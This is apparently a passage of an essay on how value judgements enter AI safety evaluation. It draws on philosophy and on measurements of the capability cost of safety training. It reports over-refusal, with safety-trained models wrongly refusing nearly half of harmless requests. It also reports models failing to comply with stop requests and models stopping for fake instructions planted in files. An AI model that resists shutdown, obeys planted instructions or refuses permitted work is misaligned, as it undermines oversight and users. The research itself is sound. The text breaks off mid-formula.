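Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) gives a reason to doubt constraints that rest on one good being worth more than another. She considers goods so different that no series of small improvements in one could outweigh the other, and finds it hard to give convincing examples. The usual ones fail when people compare a pitiful amount of the supposedly higher good with a superb amount of the lower. In AI safety, for example, few people would give up a cure for a common cancer to prevent one half-second delay in a billion stop instructions. That suggests they will trade some controllability for a large enough benefit. Someone who defends such a constraint as a right could also accept the cure, because a half-second delay violates nobody's rights.

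The case for fixing a value judgement before measuring is strongest for constraints. If a developer sets a limit of 10 ignored instructions, finds that A ignores 20 and then raises the limit to 25, the limit has not constrained the developer's choice.

### When there may be no exchange rate

Other people would be willing to trade but can't find a rate. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and incomparability)*, calls items without a common measure incommensurable, and the share of tasks solved has no obvious common measure with a count of ignored instructions. That alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because B is still better than C for anyone who wants both goods. The harder possibility is that A and B are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparison between them holds.

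The main argument for this is that a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. Suppose neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy seems better than the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it doesn't seem to follow that it is better than the career in philosophy. If the original careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better choice, so they can't have been equal. Similarly, a manager who thinks neither A nor B is better may still think so after the developer raises B's score from 84% to 84.1%. If she had considered them exactly equal, the extra tenth of a point should have made her prefer B.

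There are several explanations. One version may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, without the manager knowing which. "Better" may be too vague to give an answer, or the two may be incomparable. Chang proposes instead that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

To argue that people are not merely ignorant, Chang describes someone choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. He knows everything relevant to which tastes better to him. He can judge that neither does, and still not prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea to the coffee. Choosing an AI model isn't much like this, because the manager may not know what the failures will lead to. Chang gives a closer example, in which an appointments committee studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks such thorough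 study is positive evidence for that conclusion, and not just an absence of evidence for the alternatives.

Chang argues that such options are still comparable by imagining a chain of sculptors. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. The chain runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi, with each sculptor slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one such small change can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

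Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". A similar series of small steps can seem to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the principle about small changes assumes what Chang needs to prove. Both objections to the chaining argument are serious, but the small-improvement argument could still show that the manager has no exact exchange rate, whatever we call her situation.

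The manager might be able to give only a range, say from 0.2 to 1, with no rate inside it seeming more correct than another. B would have to solve more than 87% of tasks to win at every rate in that range, and fewer than 75% to lose at every rate. It solves 84%, so it wins at some rates and loses at others. The manager has all the data and has consulted her values, but she still has no answer. Chang's 2002 article leaves open how people can justify a choice between options on a par, a question Chang takes up in later work. The manager could commit to one version or let the people affected vote, but she wouldn't discover a correct rate either way.

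### Dewey on revising ends

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people also form their values from evidence, whereas the arguments above treat values as something people bring to it. Dewey was a pragmatist, who judged ideas by what happens when people act on them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people revise their ends as they learn what they must give up to reach them and what else results. In his Gifford Lectures, he compared beliefs about values to beliefs about nature before the scientific revolution. He said people either appealed to eternal values or accepted whatever they enjoyed, without asking how the enjoyment came about.

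According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey understood a value judgement as a kind of prediction: if people act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow, and they will value those consequences. They can test the prediction by acting on it or by imagining the results. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. As she learns this, she looks for another way across, but she also finds the lake itself less attractive. It would have been foolish to decide before setting out exactly how much reaching it was worth.

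Dewey argues that people work out how much each of their values matters while they are choosing. This is his answer to the objection that the walker was only applying values she already had, such as a wish not to get hurt. A man buying a suit usually cares more about price and durability than style. But he will wear this suit to interviews for a much better-paid job, so style may matter more than usual, and durability may hardly matter if he needs the suit only once. His old priorities may be a bad guide to this choice.

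The same applies to *w*. A hospital that sets it at 0.1 when a model drafts letters shouldn't keep that rate when the model starts adjusting drug pumps. The staff may have no settled rate until they have thought through, or seen, what happens on a ward when the model ignores an instruction. People who put values first are right that test scores don't contain *w*, but they are mistaken if they assume everyone already has one and only needs to state it.

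Dewey accepted that evidence has limits. In an earlier work he conceded that judgement eventually reaches a limit in "the brute act of holding something dear". Unless the walker cares about her safety, the bear gives her no reason to turn back. He thought she could question that concern on another occasion, but not while relying on it.

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey called desires reasonable if people had formed them in the light of actual conditions and resources. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed the book while fascists were in power in Europe, replied that fascists could pass this test because they had calculated their means carefully. Dewey also expected people to reconsider their values once they learned that those values served a small group's privileges and limited what everyone else could want or achieve. Marcuse answered that many people wanted protection, cruelty or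 relief from having to think for themselves, and might learn all this without changing their minds. He concluded that Dewey was assuming, before any test, that freedom was better than its opposite.

Advanced AI also makes it harder to test a value judgement by acting on it, because such a test works only if people can change course when they dislike the result. If a society accepts much less control over its AI systems in return for more capability, and the decision turns out badly, people may no longer be able to reverse it. They can use imagination and smaller trials instead, as Dewey recommended, but both may miss what happens at full scale. Pragmatists therefore have their own reason to value controllability highly, because people need it to correct their mistakes, including mistakes about how much controllability is worth.

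### Putnam on facts and values

Hilary Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, attacked the separation of facts from values more directly. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the “Fact/Value Entanglement”*, explains that Putnam traced the separation to Hume. Putnam thought it belonged with another sharp division that philosophers had since abandoned, between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is.

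First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises an argument of Putnam's that scientists prefer coherent and simple theories and cannot tell which theories are true without relying on such preferences. This shows that judging facts requires values. But these are scientific values, and two people who share them can still disagree about how much capability to give up for control.

Putnam's argument about "cruel" is more relevant. Calling someone cruel both describes and condemns them, and philosophers call such concepts "thick". "Reckless", which people might call an AI system, is similar. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought such a judgement could be divided into a description and an evaluation. "This model is reckless" might become "this model deletes files without checking" plus disapproval. According to Mises Review, Putnam disagreed because he thought nobody could give the descriptive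 part of "cruel" without using the word itself or a synonym. The proposed description of "reckless" has a similar problem. Deleting files without checking is harmless if they are temporary copies, so the description covers cases that nobody would call reckless, and correcting it requires asking which deletions matter.

That argument is convincing for "reckless", and it may also apply to some of the terms in safety tests. It is less convincing for "ignored 5 of 1,000 stop instructions" once testers have agreed what counts as ignoring. The office and the plant can check that count together even though they disagree completely about *w*. Putnam's argument is compatible with this. *The Last Collapse* (2022), a critical review of his book, describes his target as an inflated dichotomy between descriptive and evaluative sentences rather than an ordinary distinction.

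### What the pragmatists refute

Neither Putnam nor Dewey shows that people can do without a value premise. If a developer argues that a model is reckless and so should not be released, the word "reckless" already contains a value judgement. Putnam may be right that nobody can state that judgement as a separate premise, but the conclusion still depends on it. The walker in Dewey's example must also value something before she can learn anything from the ditch.

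Dewey has a strong case against fixing exchange rates before measuring, because people who have never seen what a failure does are badly placed to decide how much weight to give it. But a developer might then change its rate to suit the product it wants to sell. One precaution is to publish a provisional rate before testing, along with the kinds of discovery that would justify changing it. If the developer then lowers *w* from 1 to 0.3, it should be able to point to something it has learned about the harm that ignored instructions cause, rather than to the fact that A is ready to ship.

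The pragmatist reply is strongest against the idea that evidence must never overturn a value judgement, at least where exchange rates are concerned. It is less clear that every value can be revised this way. Marcuse wrote that if the people resisting fascism lost, their defeat would not refute their values. Someone might similarly think that humans should keep control of their own affairs even if an AI system would manage them better. Evidence that the system governs well gives her little reason to change her mind, because she never based her view on how well humans govern. Decades of bad human government might change her mind, as Dewey would expect, but she would not be making a factual mistake if they didn't.

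## The case for dividing the work between scientists and decision-makers

Choosing between versions A and B takes both test results and an exchange rate, but the same people don't have to supply both. Under the third position, researchers work out what would happen under each option and how likely each outcome is, and someone with the authority to decide supplies the values.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave this idea its best-known form in the early twentieth century and called it value-freedom. He accepted that researchers have values and can study values. A sociologist could investigate what a religious community thought about lending money, but she should not use her research to judge whether the community was right. She should also know her own values well enough to stop them from distorting her findings. Weber thought research could show people how to reach a goal and what else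 would happen if they pursued it, but not whether the goal was worth it. An evaluator who followed him would tell the developer that choosing B over A avoids 15 ignored instructions per 1,000 and loses 6 points of capability, but would not say which to choose.

The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives two reasons for wanting research to work like this. The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. Betz argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, and that they lose some of that power to a few experts if the experts' own goals shape the findings. His second reason, taken from Weber, concerns private decisions. Suppose an evaluator who worries about chemical plants reports only that B is the better model. An office manager who trusts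 the report will unknowingly act on the evaluator's values and buy B, although A is better at her own exchange rate of 0.1.

In *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, Bright finds a third reason in the work of the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought scientists had to uphold the ideal to keep the public's trust.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

American regulators have worked with a version of this division for decades. It comes from the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. Congress wanted the science behind rules on cancer-causing substances to be more reliable and objective, after critics challenged many federal decisions, including those on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde in home insulation.

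The Red Book's framework consisted of research, risk assessment and risk management. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* lists four steps within risk assessment. For a chemical, assessors ask whether it can cause an illness, how much more common the illness becomes as the dose rises, and how much of the chemical people encounter. They then combine the answers into a description of the risk. Risk management means choosing what to do about that risk, such as banning the chemical, setting a limit or issuing a warning.

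The same steps would work for stop instructions. Suppose users send a million a year to models that run machinery, each version ignores them at its overall rate, and 1 in 100 ignored instructions injures someone. Version A would then ignore 20,000 and injure 200 people, while B would ignore 5,000 and injure 50. An assessor can calculate these figures, but the manager has to decide whether preventing 150 injuries is worth losing 6 points of capability.

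The Red Book's committee did not think the two jobs needed separate organisations. It recommended no radical reorganisation because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving people between offices would not fix. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, reports in its own history that it has built the Red Book's principles into its practice since the book was published.

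Brian MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends the division against philosophers who think assessors should let moral considerations affect their conclusions. He concedes that people must make value judgements to decide which risks to study, which remedies to consider and how to value the consequences, and he calls the opposite view "ludicrous". He wants neutrality only in the central scientific tasks of weighing evidence, estimating quantities and choosing models.

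The values then enter through a decision analysis. Analysts list the options, describe the uncertainty and work out the consequences of each option. They attach a value to each consequence and rank the options by a criterion that the people responsible have agreed on. Anyone who dislikes the result can see which value produced it and try another.

MacGillivray's best argument is that the harm done by an error depends on how people use the estimate. If assessors overestimate the risk of a flood, the mistake does far more harm when the government resettles a town than when it improves an evacuation plan. An assessor who wanted to lean towards safety would need a different estimate for each plan. Assessments also reach people the assessors never had in mind.

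Both buyers would do better with an honest count than with one inflated out of caution. Suppose an evaluator doubles A's count from 20 to 40. A buyer with an exchange rate of 0.3 should choose A, which scores 84 to B's 82.5 on the true figures. The inflated count lowers A's score to 78, so the buyer chooses B. The chemical plant's exchange rate of 5 already reflects its fear of accidents, so using the inflated count would add the evaluator's caution to its own.

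### Findings with conditions attached

Researchers often can't give an honest count because they have too little evidence. Officials may want a yes or no on whether a family of chemicals such as dioxins causes cancer. Some philosophers argue that a scientist who gives either answer on weak evidence must have judged which mistake would be worse. Betz replies that the scientist doesn't have to give either answer. She can report a range, run the analysis with several models, or show how the result changes when the statistical test is more or less strict.

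She can also make a conditional claim about what follows if certain assumptions or values are granted. An evaluator might write, "If avoiding one ignored instruction per 1,000 is worth more than 0.4 points of capability, B is better than A." The office and the chemical plant can both accept that sentence. It includes a value judgement, but the evaluator has not endorsed it.

Betz imagines a frank scientist advising a government on a poorly understood system. She tells ministers that she can't predict the effects of their policies or even give probabilities for them. For one policy, she can list some consequences that are consistent with current knowledge, but can't exclude others. For another, she can reliably exclude certain outcomes, though many remain possible. The ministers decide how much risk to accept. Betz's example goes further than the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's proposal that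 scientists report only probabilities, because the frank scientist doesn't have enough evidence for probabilities.

Betz's real example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, scientists hardly understand a process and should say so. At higher levels, they can say whether a quantity will rise or fall, then estimate its order of magnitude, then give a range. At the highest level, they can give a full probability distribution. Betz recommends weakening a claim until it is as certain as facts that officials already rely on, such as plutonium's toxicity.

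Recent experience with AI suggests that claims this weak can still be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards. Failing to rule something out is about as weak as a finding can be, but it affected what the companies did because they had also judged that a possibility of that kind was bad enough to justify the safeguards.

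Weak claims can still cause problems when they are communicated to decision-makers. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. A minister with ten minutes to spare will want one sentence, and whoever writes it has to decide which possibilities to leave out. Betz takes seriously a related complaint, that officials may ignore advice with too many qualifications or make worse decisions because of it, though he says its proponents haven't offered detailed evidence. MacGillivray reports that people who have worked with regulators disagree. Some found that officials disliked uncertainty because it made their rules harder to defend, and others found them surprisingly receptive to it.

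### What the evaluator would report

An evaluator's report on versions A, B and C could begin with the test results and then state what follows from different values. This table treats the counts as exact and includes the option of releasing nothing, which scores zero.

| If the decision-maker ... | then the best choice is ... |
|---|---|
| would give up less than 0.4 points to avoid one ignored instruction per 1,000 | A |
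| would give up between 0.4 and 16.8 points | B |
| would give up more than 16.8 points | to release nothing |
| wants the most capable version that ignores no more than 20 | A |
| wants the most capable version that ignores no more than 10 | B |
| wants the most capable version that ignores no more than 4 | to release nothing |
| thinks capability is itself a harm | to release nothing |

Version C doesn't appear in the right-hand column, so the evaluator can advise against it whichever of these views the decision-maker holds.

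The evaluator should also report how uncertain the break-even rate in the table is. With 1,000 instructions per version, the rate had an 80% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.69, a 95% interval of 0.24 to 1.1, and a 99% interval of 0.22 to 2.7. The hospital's exchange rate of 2 is above the 80% and 95% intervals but inside the 99% interval, so it can choose B if 95% confidence is enough but needs more testing if it wants 99%. If the evaluator reports all three intervals, the hospital can decide how much confidence to require.

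The evaluator would leave blank the exchange rate, any limit on ignored instructions, the level of confidence and the recommendation. The evaluator would also not use the word "safe" unless somebody had told them what counts as safe.

This works neatly because the example has only three options and two measures. MacGillivray admits that decision analysis solves idealised versions of real problems, and that using it to find a single best policy under deep uncertainty is "an act of faith". For such cases he suggests choosing a policy that does tolerably well across many plausible futures, or acting in stages and adjusting. For example, a developer could release B to offices first and wait a year before letting anyone connect it to machinery. The decision-maker would still have to define "tolerably well".

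### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's assessments, divides the work in the same way. It aims to inform policy but "does not make specific policy recommendations", and its advisory panel does not endorse any policy either. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and the panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

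In their report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They don't tell governments which mistake is worse. They write about the future much as the frank scientist does, saying that progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically between now and 2030.

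But its contributors had to decide what to write about. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, on the grounds that uncertainty was greatest there and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, were covering the rest. Those reasons are sensible, but a minister whose main concern is biased software will find less help in the new edition, though not because its evidence is wrong. MacGillivray would expect this, since he accepts that choosing which risks to study requires value judgements. An assessment can therefore influence what governments pay attention to without recommending anything.

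### Does AI safety research work like this?

Dung argues that AI alignment researchers mostly don't state the ethical assumptions their conclusions depend on. He looked at a selection of well-known experimental papers and found that none of their abstracts identified any assumption as ethical or presented the paper's conclusions as depending on one. He accepts that only a comprehensive review could show how common this omission is.

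One of Dung's cases is a 2022 paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues on training models with human feedback. The researchers had paid crowdworkers judge which answers were helpful and harmless, and reported that alignment training made large models more capable. They recognised that deciding how an AI system ought to behave could call for ethical, legal and cultural expertise, but they did not present their main results as depending on the crowdworkers' judgements. A conditional version might read, "If crowdworkers' ratings are an adequate measure of helpfulness and harmlessness, then aligning large models made them more capable." Dung thinks mentioning the ratings in a methods section isn't enough. In his view, researchers should identify the assumption as an ethical one, state the main results as conditional on it, and acknowledge that reasonable people might assume something else.

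This is a complaint about how researchers write, and they could fix it by adding a sentence to the abstract. Dung's next objection is harder to answer. If values affect every stage of a study and researchers state each value judgement as a condition, their findings will carry too many conditions for anyone to use. Even ten assumptions with two options each produce 1,024 combinations.

Dung's remedy is to find out which assumptions most affect the result and to state them. If eight of the ten assumptions make no difference in any combination, the 1,024 cases reduce to four. MacGillivray also recommends sensitivity analysis, but warns that it can be expensive and that the effort should suit the size of the problem.

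Testing assumptions one at a time can miss the ones that matter. For a buyer with an exchange rate of 1, B beats A by 79 to 70. If the evaluator stops counting harmless half-second delays, and this lowers A's count from 20 to 13 but leaves B's at 5, B still wins by 79 to 77. If the evaluator instead keeps the original counts but switches to tasks that customers actually set, and B solves 80% of them while A still solves 90%, B wins by 75 to 70. An evaluator who checked the two changes separately would conclude that neither mattered, but if both are made together, A wins by 77 to 75. MacGillivray similarly warns that changing one input at a time is a poor method when errors are correlated.

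So a short list of conditions can make a report manageable, provided the evaluator tests combinations. But it doesn't address Dung's last point, that people need value judgements to decide which alternatives to consider. A sensitivity analysis can only show that an assumption matters if somebody thinks to vary it. An evaluator who considers any exchange rate below 0.5 irresponsible might test rates from 0.5 to 5 and report that B is best "at every reasonable rate". The arithmetic would be correct, but the conclusion would leave out the office's view. The evaluator might also never consider fitting A with a separate off switch.

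Dung is right that some value judgements are inescapable, but this need not seriously damage the division of labour. Including an exchange rate as a row in a table is a much smaller commitment than choosing it, and people with opposite views can agree that both of their rates should be included. Evaluators can also ask buyers, neighbours and critics what to vary before running the analysis, then publish the data so that anyone can add a row later. Betz treats value-free research as an ideal to approach, and says scientists may lack the means to identify every uncertainty. On that view, an evaluator who forgot the off switch should improve the report, but the omission doesn't justify choosing exchange rates for everyone else.

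### Who should supply the values

The division of labour leaves the decision-maker with considerable power, and in AI the decision-maker has so far often been a company. Even if its evaluators leave the exchange rate open, its executives may then set it. Dung notes that a few profit-seeking companies do most of the leading alignment research and also lead the race to build more capable systems. He proposes more public funding, partly to weaken commercial pressure and partly so that researchers with different values can challenge each other's assumptions. More public funding would improve the evidence, but it would not settle who should choose the exchange rate.

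Dung borrows a distinction from the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who was writing about the values that scientists themselves rely on. On a political approach, these values should have democratic legitimacy, meaning they should in some way come from the public. On an ethical approach, they should be the correct values, found through moral reasoning.

The approaches can give different answers. In a country where most people use AI in offices, a fair public process might produce an exchange rate of 0.1, which favours A. A philosopher might then argue convincingly that this rate neglects the few people who live beside chemical plants and should be 5. On the political approach, the government has good reason to use 0.1 even if the philosopher is right, whereas on the ethical approach it should use 5. The political approach can let a majority impose danger on a minority, unless the process also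 protects the minority's rights. The ethical approach needs somebody to decide which moral argument is correct, and a company with a model to sell would probably favour its own arguments.

Dung recommends combining them. Researchers should scrutinise their value assumptions as rigorously as their technical work, and ethicists and the public should scrutinise those assumptions too. Public opinion should inform and modestly constrain researchers' choices, but not dictate them. He adds that many people went into alignment research because of their own moral convictions, and a liberal society should leave them some room to act on those convictions. This advice is reasonable for a researcher choosing what to study, but it is less useful to a regulator, who must issue one rule and needs to know what happens when the public and the ethicists disagree. The political approach suits regulators better,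 because people who will never agree about ethics can still accept a fair procedure.

Dung suggests consulting the public through citizens' panels, large and demographically representative groups that hear from experts and then deliberate together. He prefers this to public debate alone because media companies have incentives that can distort that debate. MacGillivray observes that in existing exercises of this kind, the public mostly considers how to frame a problem and what to value, while specialists make the scientific inferences. A panel on the three versions would similarly take the count of ignored instructions as given and discuss how bad it is when a model ignores one.

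The evaluator's table would make the panel's job easier, because members would only have to agree on a row, not an exact exchange rate. But the experts who brief the panel must choose what to show it, just as the evaluator must choose what to list. Members who spend the morning on accidents at chemical plants may well settle on a higher rate than members who spend it on spreadsheets. Letting people on opposing sides choose some of the witnesses would help balance what the panel sees.

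Another difficulty is that a panel may need months, while a developer may want to release its model next week. A government could convene the panel in advance to set rates or limits for broad kinds of use, such as drafting letters or adjusting drug pumps, and reconvene it when an accident or a new capability gave its members reason to reconsider.

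## What has been measured about the cost of safety

If making a model safer doesn't reduce its capability, nobody has to decide how much capability to give up for safety. Whether it reduces capability, and by how much, is an empirical question. Since early 2025, several groups have tried to answer it by training models for safety and testing them before and after.

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the general capability that a model loses when developers make it safer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

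tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model scores 60 before and 55 after, the tax is 5. If its score rises to 62, the tax is −2. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a version that treats any gain as a tax of zero:

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

Both formulas cover only the tests that go into the score. If the score is an average, a gain on one test can cancel out a loss on another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. Experiments have to establish whether the loss is inevitable, so the subtraction is a better definition.

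### How much safety training can cost

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is open and has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, where each refusal followed a short piece of stock reasoning, and SafeChain, where the reasoning was long.

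They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (more mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and had another model judge the answers.

| Version of s1.1-32B | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.80% |
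| After DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.80% |

Safety training lowered the model's accuracy by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 points, nearly half its original accuracy, with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight processors. Its examples all had the same short reasoning, so the model may have learnt to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

Among the three versions, the safer ones are less accurate. Someone who would give up less than 0.24 points of accuracy to remove one percentage point of harmful answers should prefer the original model. SafeChain is the better choice for someone who would give up between 0.24 and 0.79 points, and DirectRefusal for someone who would give up more.

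The smaller drop in accuracy is less certain than the larger one. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain is a difference of three problems. DirectRefusal cut accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 from 91.6% to 48.8%, which is far too large a drop to be chance.

The loss of accuracy also varied between models. On GPQA, SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy by only about 1 point and reduced its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered a third model, LIMO32B, from 49.49% to 41.41% accuracy and slightly raised its share of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%. For LIMO32B, the safety training was a dominated option, because leaving the model unchanged was better on both measures.

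### Ways of reducing the loss

Developers may be able to lower the tax if it depends on how they train a model. Ordinary training can change every parameter, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that this alters much more of the model than learning to refuse requires. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters contains 16 million numbers. In the most restricted form of LoRA, the correction to that grid is one column multiplied by one row, so training sets only 8,000 numbers.

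Researchers trained reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the DirectRefusal data. Training with LoRA made the models about as safe as ordinary training did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14-billion model got slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion model slightly worse at AIME, while the 7-billion model improved across the tests. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training.

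They also found that LoRA was no longer effective on an ordinary instruction-following model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.33 to 57.30 after ordinary safety training, and to 51.39 with LoRA.

Another possible cause is the training data. Safety examples usually come from a different model, whose reasoning may be unlike what the model in training would write. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. Where a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they kept the original wording. Most of their experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters, s1.1-7B. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after ordinary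 training on the DirectRefusal dataset, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten examples. Rewriting therefore reduced the loss from 39.3 points to 9.1, which is still substantial.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues changed the training step using a method called gradient projection. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters has the most effect. In a model with two parameters, for example, safety might improve fastest if the first falls by 3 units while the second rises by 4. If lowering the first parameter damages general ability and changing the second doesn't, projection drops the first change and keeps the second. A small step then improves safety by only 64% as much (16 ÷ 25), but without damaging general ability. For a real model, they used a few hundred examples of general tasks to estimate which directions to protect, and updated the estimate during training.

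Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differed a great deal from test to test:

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH) | 88.77 | 88.34 | 89.97 |
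| Coping with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 |

With projection, the tax disappeared on three of the six tests and was small on two more, but the model recovered almost none of its loss on misleading wording. The model was also slightly less safe than after ordinary training, scoring 87.37 instead of 90.48 on StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49, so preserving capability required more computing. The researchers tested models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

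### Has the cost reached zero?

Sun, Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim to have removed the tax. They combined gradient projection with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. They used what they call verifiable rewards, where a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. For safety, another language model, GPT-4o, graded whether the reasoning recognised a harmful request, whether the response avoided harmful content, whether the answer matched the reasoning and whether it offered useful advice. This grading is more detailed than a single safety score, though less verifiable than running code.

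They write that projection effectively eliminates the tax. Their proof shows this only for the first-order effect, meaning the effect of a sufficiently small training step. Real steps are larger and can still do some damage, but the proof gives an upper limit on that damage.

Averaged over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the tax was indeed zero for two of the three smaller models:

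- 1.5 billion parameters: 45.94 before, 47.39 after
- 7 billion: 65.50 before, 64.82 after
- 14 billion: 73.35 before, 73.84 after

Some of the losses within these averages look real. The 7-billion model fell from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and the 14-billion model fell from 67.65 to 64.55 on general knowledge. The 14-billion model's average rose, but it would have fallen slightly if the model had not solved one more AIME problem than before. The average change can fairly be described as about zero, which is a much better result than Huang and colleagues reported a year earlier.

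The averages also leave out wrongful refusals, which users would notice. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.67% of harmless requests, while the version whose safety scores match the main results refused 47.67%. Extra training on harmless examples lowered this to 22.33%, but also reduced the average safety score from 98.99 to 96.05. A developer choosing between those two versions has to decide whether avoiding about 25 wrongful refusals per 100 harmless requests justifies losing about 3 points of safety.

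This is also the only one of these methods tested on a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's general knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while its combined score for safe answers and safe reasoning rose from 47.11 to 78.40. This is encouraging evidence that the method works at scale. But all the models in these experiments are open, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so the loss in capability could be quite different for the leading models of late 2026.

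### Refusing requests is not the same as being controllable

Most of these experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how controllable it is. A model could refuse every question about explosives and still keep working after someone told it to stop. A perfectly controllable model might do something terrible because its operator asked. So evidence that models lose little performance when they learn to refuse doesn't show that they would lose little when made controllable.

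In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured controllability more directly. They inserted stop requests at different points in recorded coding and computing tasks, and gave seven recent models a way to check that each request came from the operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in a third. These rates, equal to 8, 36 and 14 per 1,000, are close to the invented figures for versions A, B and C. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply with 11.7% of requests in the hardest set. The study tested finished models, so it didn't measure how much capability the developers gave up to reach these rates.

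The experiment did show another drawback of obedience, since an obedient model may stop when it shouldn't. Before giving the models a way to check who had sent a request, Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests in the hardest set, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes. Qwen stopped for none of the fakes, but failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests. With the check, Qwen's failures on genuine requests fell to 11.7%, and those of another model, Kimi K3, fell from 29.1% to 3.9%. The check is part of the software around the model, so it requires no retraining. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with it on the hardest tasks, with a failure rate of 8.5% instead of 6.7%.

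For the cost of training a system to accept shutdown, the nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from very simple simulations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents that move around a grid of squares. They wanted the agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, because an agent that wants more time has a reason to resist being switched off. Their measure of neutrality is

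neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

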